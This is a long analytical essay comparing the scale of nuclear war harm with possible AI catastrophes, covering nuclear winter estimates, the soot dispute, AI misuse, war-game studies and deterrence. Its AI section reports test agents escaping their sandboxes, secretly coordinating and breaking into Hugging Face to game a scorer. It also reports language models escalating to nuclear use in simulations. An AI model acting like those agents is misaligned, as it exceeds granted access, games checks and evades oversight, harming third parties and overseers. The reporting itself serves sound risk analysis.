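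The 27-million-tonne war is closer to what India and Pakistan could fight. Suppose that India fires 100 weapons of 50 kilotons at Pakistani cities and Pakistan fires 150 at Indian ones. The Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometres with 15 kilotons, so each of these weapons burns about 43, and all 250 burn about 10,800. If each square kilometre holds 11,500 people, and each person's share of the buildings, furniture and fuel comes to 11 tonnes, about 1.4 billion tonnes of material burns. If 2 per cent of it turns into soot that reaches the stratosphere, that makes 27 million tonnes. (These are round numbers that reproduce the study's total. The real calculation goes city by city.)

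The explosions and fires kill 97 million people. Toon, Robock and colleagues calculated in 2019 that wars of about this size would cut sunlight at the surface by 20 to 35 per cent, cool the planet by 2 to 5 °C and reduce rainfall by 15 to 30 per cent, with recovery taking more than ten years. Cold countries would suffer most because their growing seasons are already short. Canada's production of the main crops would fall by 96 per cent in the second year, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions*. By the end of that year, 1.4 billion people have starved, about 14 times as many as the explosions and fires killed.

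Human choices matter again once the harvests fail, but how much depends on the size of the war. In the smallest of the six modelled wars, world calorie production falls by about 7 per cent. That would be the worst fall since records began in 1961, but the remaining 93 per cent would still feed everyone if countries shared it. The estimate of 255 million deaths in that war therefore depends on the assumption that trade stops. In the largest war, calorie production from crops falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years, and the remaining tenth would not feed everyone however it was shared.

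Researchers disagree about how much people could do to prevent famine after the wars in between. The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War* claims that once the food supply drops by a quarter or a half, people will starve however well they manage what is left. This is probably too pessimistic. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, describes a study by Rivers and colleagues, who concluded that people could prevent many, and perhaps all, of the famine deaths if trade continued and farmers and factories adapted quickly.

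Xia assumes that trade stops after a nuclear war, while Rivers assumes that it continues. Both are predictions about what governments would do. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, governments that feared shortages banned exports even though their ports were intact, and this made the shortages worse elsewhere. After a nuclear war, Xia's assumption seems more realistic, at least in the first months. But governments could decide to keep trading, and a plan agreed beforehand might save hundreds of millions of people.

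Xia and her colleagues left out some measures that would save lives, such as planting hardier crops, and some effects that would cause more deaths. The Nation points out that they did not model fallout or the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground through a damaged ozone layer. They also assumed that farmers would still have fuel and fertiliser. Jehn cites research in which losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies reduces harvests by up to 70 per cent, and some of that loss would add to the loss from cold. So a famine could follow a large war even without a nuclear winter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* similarly argues that water, power and financial systems depend on each other so closely that a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far beyond the blast zones.

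### The dispute over the soot

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the first full nuclear winter study in 1983. They modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, without winds or oceans, and found that the land could cool to between −15 and −25 °C. Other scientists objected that heat stored in the oceans would reduce the cooling. Later models that included oceans gave milder results, which some people called a "nuclear autumn". Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large international studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but supported the main one.

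The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He didn't deny that a war could cool the planet, but he thought there were too many uncertainties to know whether it would. In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia, but it stayed low and rain soon removed it. This didn't refute the theory, because scattered oil fires are different from a burning city, but it showed that a lot of black smoke won't necessarily reach the stratosphere.

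Toon, Robock and their colleagues revived the subject in 2007 by studying a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They estimated that it would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet by about 1.25 °C for several years. Critics have disputed the soot estimate ever since.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modeled the same war but simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave about the same cooling as Robock's. But in their simulation of the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes, the vast majority of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.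 The two groups therefore disagree about whether the soot would rise high into the atmosphere, but not about the cooling it would cause there.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that Reisner's group had simulated the wrong kind of city. The group had simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn per square kilometre than central Karachi or Mumbai, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. Reisner's group ran the model again with much more fuel and still got no firestorm. That answers part of the objection, but Hiroshima did have a firestorm, so a model that doesn't produce one even with plenty of fuel may be missing something.

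Most current models of rising smoke cannot represent moisture and clouds properly, according to the National Academies, so they may misjudge how much soot reaches the stratosphere. When moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the air higher. Tarshish and Romps found in 2022 that smoke from a firestorm needs this extra heat to reach the stratosphere. But the same clouds may also rain out some of the soot on its way up. Scientists at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons design laboratory, found in 2020 that the climate effect also depends heavily on how much fuel the city contains. In their simulations with enough fuel, soot rose high and the planet cooled for years.

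The table of Xia's results shows roughly how much this dispute matters. If only a fifth of the expected soot reached the stratosphere, the war with 27 million tonnes would have the climate of the war with 5 million, and deaths from hunger would fall from 1.4 billion to somewhat over 255 million. The largest war would still put 30 million tonnes into the stratosphere, enough on Xia's other assumptions to starve more than 1.4 billion people. If hardly any soot rose, the explosions in that war would still kill 360 million people, about 4 per cent of humanity. The war would then be a global catastrophe, in the sense of killing a tenth of humanity, only if fallout and the collapse of trade and industry killed several hundred million more. That might well happen, but nobody has modelled those effects as carefully as the cooling from soot.

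Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected nuclear war to cause severe cooling, known as nuclear winter, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes little sense if its smoke would starve the country that launched it. Such an interest would be a good reason to check their work, but it wouldn't show that the work is wrong. Jehn adds that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. He also reports that critics consider Robock's group too pessimistic, and that many of the studies predicting severe cooling share the same simulations.

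The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute, although it had access to classified information for part of its work. It did no modelling of its own and gave no death tolls for its four scenarios, the largest of which uses 2,000 warheads. It said the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the famine, and it was especially unsure about the fires and how people would behave. It also thought a country at war would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it, which is another reason to doubt Xia's largest war scenario. Congress had excluded fallout from the committee's task.

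New modelling in 2026 has mostly explored the effects of soot, and has done less to show how much soot a war would produce. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions near the border between Ukraine and Russia, again with 5 million tonnes of soot. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports that in the simulation the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by up to 5 °C and the United States by up to 4 °C. The disturbance lasted about six years. About 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material fell in the southern hemisphere, but Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины* gives the highest total dose in distant countries as 0.9 millisieverts, less than most people receive from natural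 sources in a year.

Rambler also points out that the soot figure comes from calculations for South Asia. This is a serious problem because a war in the border region with those weapons would probably produce much less soot. A supplement to the study estimates that the whole region, which has 30 million inhabitants, contains between 210 and 450 million tonnes of burnable material. If 2 per cent of what burns turns into soot, 5 million tonnes of soot requires 250 million tonnes of fuel, more than half of the region's total even on the higher estimate. A hundred bombs of that size would burn only about 1,300 of the region's 600,000 square kilometres. The simulation is still useful as a test of what 5 million tonnes of soot would do at that latitude.

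The latitude of a nuclear war also affects how much it damages the ozone layer. In simulations by Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues, a relatively small war in South Asia does as much damage as a larger one between the United States and Russia (described in Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*).

A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is reviewing this evidence, in the first UN study of its kind since 1988. The General Assembly created the panel in December 2024, and its report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the study, China voted for it, and most of the other nuclear states abstained. The panel was still working in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects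 of a Nuclear War*.

### Whether such a war could end humanity

Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is one of the panel's deputy chairs, wants the panel to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). He said this at its first meeting, before the panel had begun its studies. Most researchers who have looked at the question doubt that a nuclear war would kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

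In Xia's worst case, more than a billion people are still alive at the end of the second year. Many of them would be in the southern hemisphere, which has few likely targets and large oceans that would help keep it warm. Australia could still feed its population in that scenario, partly because it grows so much wheat in places that are now warm. New Zealand would have a harder time if it relied on crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* compared the country's needs with its present output of frost-resistant crops and found a shortfall of 71 per cent in the most severe winter with no trade. New Zealanders would have to plant far more of these crops, but they would also have sheep, cattle and fish, which the calculation leaves out.

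Stored food would do a good deal to prevent extinction, though little to prevent mass death. Jehn estimates that the world stores about nine months' supply, which would run out long before the sunlight returned if everyone shared it. If only a tenth of humanity were alive, it would be enough for more than seven years, though much of the food would spoil or be in the wrong place.

People could also produce food that needs little sunlight or warmth. Researchers have studied seaweed, simple greenhouses, hardier crops moved towards the tropics, and protein that bacteria make from gas in industrial tanks. Jehn sees nothing in physics or present technology that would prevent humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter, and expects trade and coordination to be the main difficulties. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* worked out balanced diets from these foods for the 150-million-tonne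 case, but warned that much depends on how much industry and trade survive. Seaweed and hardy crops are therefore a better reason for optimism than industrial tanks, since a few isolated communities could grow them without much help.

Toon is less willing to rule out extinction. He thinks the deaths could approach the population of the planet, and he compares nuclear winter to the aftermath of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, when about 75 per cent of known species died out, though he says the asteroid's effects were more extreme. One estimate is that its fires produced 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in the largest nuclear war that Coupe and Xia studied. Some small mammals survived the aftermath without the greenhouses and tinned food that people could use.

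Other doubts concern effects that nobody has examined properly. Jehn cites a 2026 study that found the ground would freeze deep enough to disrupt drinking water across large parts of the northern hemisphere, and suspects there are more such surprises. Very little modern research covers how the cold would affect ecosystems. Several of these effects would occur together, and studying each one separately could miss their combined impact. These gaps are a fair reason not to call extinction impossible, although an unknown effect would have to reach every inhabited island to cause it.

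A war could also be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt anything like the present world. Even if it killed 99.9 per cent of humanity, about 8 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive when farming began. Their descendants would have books and plenty of scrap metal, but the most accessible coal and oil would already be gone, and a much poorer society might fight over what was left. Historians have no collapse on this scale to study, and climate models don't help much because most simulations of nuclear winter end after 15 or 20 years.

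## Where AI's dangers come from and whether they could reach the same scale

A physicist estimating how many people a warhead could kill starts with its yield and its target, but AI has no equivalent of yield. No AI system has yet caused mass deaths, although armed forces have used AI to help find targets in war. Anyone who thinks AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war therefore has to explain what would start the harm and how it would reach hundreds of millions of people.

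*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sorts the dangers by how they start. In misuse, people use AI unethically, usually with malicious aims. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these two categories drew attention only to the last step before the harm, so they added structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation so much that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

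The railways before the First World War are an example of how a technology could contribute to millions of deaths even if nobody misused it and it worked as intended. On one account, the timetables for moving troops were so tightly linked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

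### Deliberate attacks with AI's help

A terrorist who uses AI to start an epidemic or to disable a power grid is misusing it, so the harm has a social origin. The harm from an epidemic could spread further, because a contagious pathogen copies itself and one release can reach people on other continents. The influenza of 1918, which nobody designed, killed tens of millions of people. In a biological attack, the destructive capacity would come from the pathogen rather than from AI.

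The best language models outscore experts on written questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which suggests that AI could help a great deal. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

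The tasks modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The statistical range for the ratio between the groups runs from about a quarter to 2.6. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider, at 80 per cent against 62.5 per cent. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than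 in the other group.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned analysis. The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

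This is mildly reassuring about beginners who used the models of mid-2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who might benefit more from AI. Even a firm estimate of 1.4 would apply only to how often attackers succeed. If five in a hundred would have succeeded without AI, seven would succeed with it. The number of people each attack killed would still depend on the pathogen.

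Cyber attacks are harder to connect to mass death. An attacker who shuts down electricity or water kills people indirectly, and only until engineers repair the network, whereas nobody can recall a biological virus once it is released. No cyber attack so far has killed people in large numbers.

The evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks is much stronger than the evidence on biology. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. It expected many other models, including freely available ones, to match them soon. Companies have a commercial reason to call their products powerful, but OpenAI made these claims while explaining how its models had broken into another company.

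Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how cyber attacks could do far more damage. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once it begins. A cyber attack could then help start a war whose weapons kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Competition between developers

In early 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

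This route comes closest to the critics' own account of AI. Its origin is entirely social, and the people involved did not want to hurt anyone. More skilful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

But competition cannot cause more harm than the technology can do. Uber's engineers made a reckless decision about a car, and the car killed one person. The same decision about a system that could help design pathogens might kill far more people, but only because that system could do more damage.

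Rival states are under similar pressure, and they have no regulator above them. Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, knew that autonomous weapons could go wrong. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

### AI and the decision to fight a nuclear war

AI could contribute to billions of deaths without any destructive capacity of its own by making nuclear war more likely. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models behave when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

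GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games: six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the side that had chosen the original action.

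In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. There were three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when a simulated accident escalated a lesser step chosen by GPT-5.2. No model chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side de-escalate only about a quarter of the time.

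The models differed greatly in how readily they escalated. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played one scenario for 40 turns without going further than nuclear warnings, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game that had no deadline. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won three-quarters of its games. Payne suspects that training had made it restrained but that time pressure could overcome this, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. His finding suggests that testing a model in calm conditions is not enough to show that it is safe.

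The 95 per cent figure is the share of games, not of decisions, in which nuclear weapons were used. An average game lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If the decisions had been independent, a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would have produced nuclear use in 95 per cent of games (1 − 0.91^31 ≈ 0.95). They were not independent, and the models probably used nuclear weapons more often than that, but how often can't be calculated from the share of games alone.

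The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more violent action each turn generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show whether the models are more warlike than human leaders. But Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

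Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. They may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Or the human reluctance to use these weapons may seem stronger than it is, because no great powers have yet fought under enough pressure to break it. The simulation cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is, people are more likely to use nuclear weapons under extreme pressure than their record suggests, whatever that implies about AI.

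Payne also writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The war scholar Peter Singer makes this the main point of his reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He argues that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

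Singer thinks armed forces want AI for a different kind of fighting than nuclear war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped to track and sort them. Iran used AI to track ships and helicopters. But most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance, so armed forces don't need AI to find them.

Singer's main worry is that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Leaders today seem to believe that coming second in AI would leave them helpless, whereas Germany still thought it was in the naval race with Britain when it launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912. Leaders also find it hard to judge how good a rival's AI is, because they can't count it as they count ships or warheads. Even with missiles, which could be counted, Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet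 Union was far ahead. Singer adds that new gliding missiles, which steer with AI's help, could approach without early detection, reducing the time to decide on a response from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten.

He is persuasive about the launch order as things stand, but his claim that it will never change is too strong. Work's remark about autonomous weapons describes how governments might give up control they would rather keep. A president can also keep the final decision but base it on a warning from software, with a few minutes to check that warning.

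AI could make nuclear war more likely without playing any part in the decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state whose AI helps it track a rival's missiles and submarines. The rival then fears for its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and might escalate first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were not sure how plausible this was. Such a war would have an entirely social origin, and AI would not have increased the number of people the war could kill.

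### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large cyber attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had given them fewer safeguards than it gives its products. The agents got out of their isolated environments, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers, and obtained some private data.

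OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

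The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They had inferred that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers, and they broke into another company to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include one.

People had several chances to prevent this, but OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May, but the managers handling a related security problem in early July did not understand what those messages meant. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. It noticed the continuing activity on 19 July, more than a week after the July test began.

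METR's investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details, and because METR relied on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of the material. But OpenAI's own account is just as alarming, even though the company had good reason to play the incident down. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

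The incident is good evidence that the first part of a catastrophe through loss of control could happen. Hundreds of agents can work together for days and obtain access that nobody gave them, in pursuit of a test score. The incident also supports an old argument that loss of control would be dangerous because access, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a system may take them from people without any hostile aim.

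But nobody died, and the incident doesn't show how such a system could kill on a large scale. To do that, the system would need a means of killing, such as a pathogen, weapons or control over machinery that people depend on. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called present systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (quoted in Brown University, 2026). He also said that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which he thought might itself make them dangerous.

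The limits that LeCun described did not stop OpenAI's agents from later carrying out a long and complicated attack on computers. Those limits may still apply in laboratories, judging by the errors that Hong's participants received. A system without capable robots would also have to hire, persuade or deceive people to do its physical work. That is a real obstacle, but not a permanent one, because both robots and models are improving.

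### Whether loss of control is still a social danger

A critic could say the attack on Hugging Face had a social origin. People at OpenAI built the models, unintentionally reinforced the models' cheating, reduced the safeguards and overlooked the warnings. If they had acted differently, the attack would not have happened.

AI safety researchers disagree about what to call such cases. One reader of the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took it to mean that much of the risk may come from negligence, where nobody intends a catastrophe but someone is still to blame. Rohin Shah replied that people already blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thinks "structural", rather than "accident", suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

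A danger has a social origin if it does harm *only* through human decisions, institutions or conflicts. Shah is right that an accident can be somebody's fault, but fault alone doesn't meet that test. In a deliberate nuclear war, people decide both to build the weapons and to fire them. People also decided to build and test the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but no person decided on the attack.

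If people's decision to build something were enough to make its dangers social, then a collapsing dam, a melting reactor and every other failure of technology would be social dangers too. The critics' first premise, that AI harms people only through human relations, would then be true, but only because the same is true of everything people make. It would also give no reason to expect a limited death toll, since a dam can drown a city even though people built it.

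If every government trusted every other, nuclear warheads would be dangerous only through accident or theft. But a laboratory with no rivals or shareholders could still train a powerful AI system and misunderstand how it would behave. The danger would probably be smaller, because the laboratory could take more time over its tests. The risk of losing control of AI therefore comes only partly from human conflict.

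A critic can't rule out mass death from AI by arguing that its dangers come entirely from human relations. That premise is false if loss of control is partly technical. Even if loss of control is entirely social, we know from nuclear weapons that a danger with a social origin can still cause mass death.

### How AI differs from a bomb

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has listed reasons to think it is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb has no aims, and it cannot copy or improve itself. Scientists understand how it works and can calculate its yield before detonating it. When someone feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Manhattan Project physicists calculated that it could not. Nobody knows how to do such a calculation for a new AI model, and OpenAI learned what its agents could do to Hugging Face only after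 they had done it.

Once a company has trained a model, it can also run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a state needs more fissile material for each additional warhead. In its test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from a small number of models.

Other items on Yudkowsky's list are weaker evidence about the hazard itself. He points out that politicians take nuclear weapons seriously and that venture capitalists don't fund them, but these points concern how people treat the two dangers. He also notes that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity. A machine smarter than humanity might well be more dangerous than any bomb, but the comparison gives no reason to think anyone will build one.

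At a conference in Cannes in February 2024, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous". According to *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024), his reason was that AI is meant to make people smarter, while nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out cities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, replied that his own concern was a possible disaster, not a certain one. He also mentioned human cloning as a technology that people had decided to handle carefully.

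Knowing what something is for tells us little about how much harm it can do. Uber built its car to carry passengers, and OpenAI ran its July test to find out what safeguards its models needed. But purpose does affect what evidence we have about the harm. A warhead has one use, so governments could test it for that use and measure the result. Nobody has, or should want, a comparable record of AI killing people.

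At the same event, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, made a better objection. She said that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. On this view, the counterpart of AI is nuclear physics, which led to power stations and medical treatments as well as bombs. Anyone who fears an AI catastrophe must therefore identify an AI equivalent of the bomb. An engineered pathogen could be deadly enough, but the one large trial with beginners did not show that AI enables them to do such work. A system that escaped human control and found its own way to kill might be deadlier, but nobody has seen one.

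Nuclear weapons cannot supply the missing evidence about AI's destructive capacity. Someone who argues that AI could kill billions because nuclear weapons could is inferring the scale of a danger from its social origin. Critics make the same mistake when they conclude from that origin that the harm must be small.

CISAC suggests that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear attack because its harm would build up through connected systems, as disinformation spreads distrust and social media algorithms deepen political divisions. The comparison is partly apt. Most victims of a nuclear winter would die far from any explosion, and AI could likewise do its worst damage through the failure of institutions that people rely on, with no single event marking the start.

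But nuclear winter would be rapid by comparison, and scientists have roughly estimated each step from the smoke to the famine. Nobody has similar estimates for the steps from disinformation to mass death. Distrust could make a war more likely or stop people from cooperating against an epidemic, but the direct cause of death would be the weapons or the disease.

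## Deterrence between nuclear powers and between AI powers

Each of the hundred companies in the earlier example took a dangerous shortcut because it kept the profit while all of them shared the risk. A state considering an attack on a nuclear power has different incentives, because it would suffer the retaliation itself. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, and it is the main way the wish to survive might prevent a nuclear war. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars and must from then on be to avert them.

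Retaliation can deter an attack even if it isn't certain to follow. Suppose an attack would gain a state *G*, but has a probability *p* of provoking retaliation that would inflict a loss of *C*. Attacking is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *pC*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1,000, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack, because the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than the gain. Nuclear weapons make *C* enormous, so they can deter even when few people expect anyone to use them.

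### What a nuclear threat needs

To deter others, a state needs weapons that work and can reach their targets. It also has to persuade its enemies that it would use them, which is harder. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, credits Henry Kissinger with identifying the difficulty in 1957. A threat to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying it out could ruin the country that made it. Europeans asked whether an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris. In the early 1960s the United States shifted to "flexible response", which gave it smaller options, including nuclear weapons for the battlefield. A smaller threat is easier to believe because it is easier for a leader to carry out, so the change may also have made it easier for a war to turn nuclear.

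The weapons must also be able to survive an enemy's first strike. If one surprise attack could destroy them all, they would deter nobody and would give the enemy a reason to attack early. States therefore put missiles on submarines, on lorries or in reinforced silos so that enough would remain to retaliate. When both sides have this second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD).

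A threat can deter an enemy only if he knows about it. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing launch authority to lower officers if an attack cut off the leadership. It might have discouraged an American strike on Moscow if the Soviet Union hadn't kept it secret. Deterrence also needs leaders who consider the consequences of their actions and control their own forces. They don't have to be perfectly rational, but no threat of punishment will stop someone who wants to die or an officer who fires by mistake.

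### Threats that nobody would carry out on purpose

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose the winner gains 1, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. A driver should keep going only if he is more than 99 per cent sure that the other will swerve. But a driver who convinces the other that he *cannot* swerve, perhaps by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, forces the other to give way, though if both drivers do this, they will crash and die.

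The economist Thomas Schelling used this kind of reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how a leader could use a threat he would never choose to carry out. He called it a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government puts its forces on alert or sends ships to stop another country's ships. Each step makes a nuclear war a little more likely, even though nobody has decided to fight one, because someone may panic or misunderstand an order. The other side can believe that this risk is real without believing that anyone would start the war deliberately. The side less willing to bear the risk gives way first.

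This makes threats credible by reducing leaders' control over what happens. It works only if the risk is real, so a government that makes such threats often enough will eventually set off the disaster it threatened.

Kluth thinks the competition to build AI resembles a game of Chicken, with extinction as the crash. The comparison has an important flaw, because both drivers in Chicken know what a crash would do to them, while the people racing to build AI disagree about whether it will lead to extinction. Those who don't expect extinction have no reason to back down to avoid it.

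### How two states that want peace can start a war

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A government that builds missile defences may only want to protect its cities. Its rival sees that the government could now attack first and shoot down the rival's few surviving missiles, so it builds more. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Early submarine missiles eased the dilemma because they were accurate enough to destroy a city in retaliation but not a missile in its silo, so they were of little use for a first strike.

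The danger is greatest when a leader thinks an attack may be coming. Suppose his country would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first, but 60 if it struck first, because the enemy would have fewer weapons left to fire back. If he puts the chance of an attack at *q*, the expected damage from waiting is 100*q*, so he does better to strike if *q* is above 0.6. If the enemy's weapons were so well hidden that his country would suffer 95 units of damage even after striking first, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and he would need to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. In general, the threshold is the damage his country would suffer if it struck first divided by the damage it would suffer if it were struck first.

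This model gives the leader one decision with two choices, but a real leader could also telephone his opponent, scatter his bombers or wait an hour for better information. It assumes that he can put a number on the chance of an attack, that waiting does no harm if no attack comes, and that he cares only about harm to his own country. It also leaves out the smoke, which could make striking first worse for his country even if nobody fired back.

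A leader's estimate of *q* depends on what he thinks his opponent fears, and this can lead two peaceful governments into war. Suppose that neither knows what kind of leader the other has, and that both believe leaders come in the following proportions:

| Kind of leader | Number out of 100 | Strikes if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 20 | strikes in any case |
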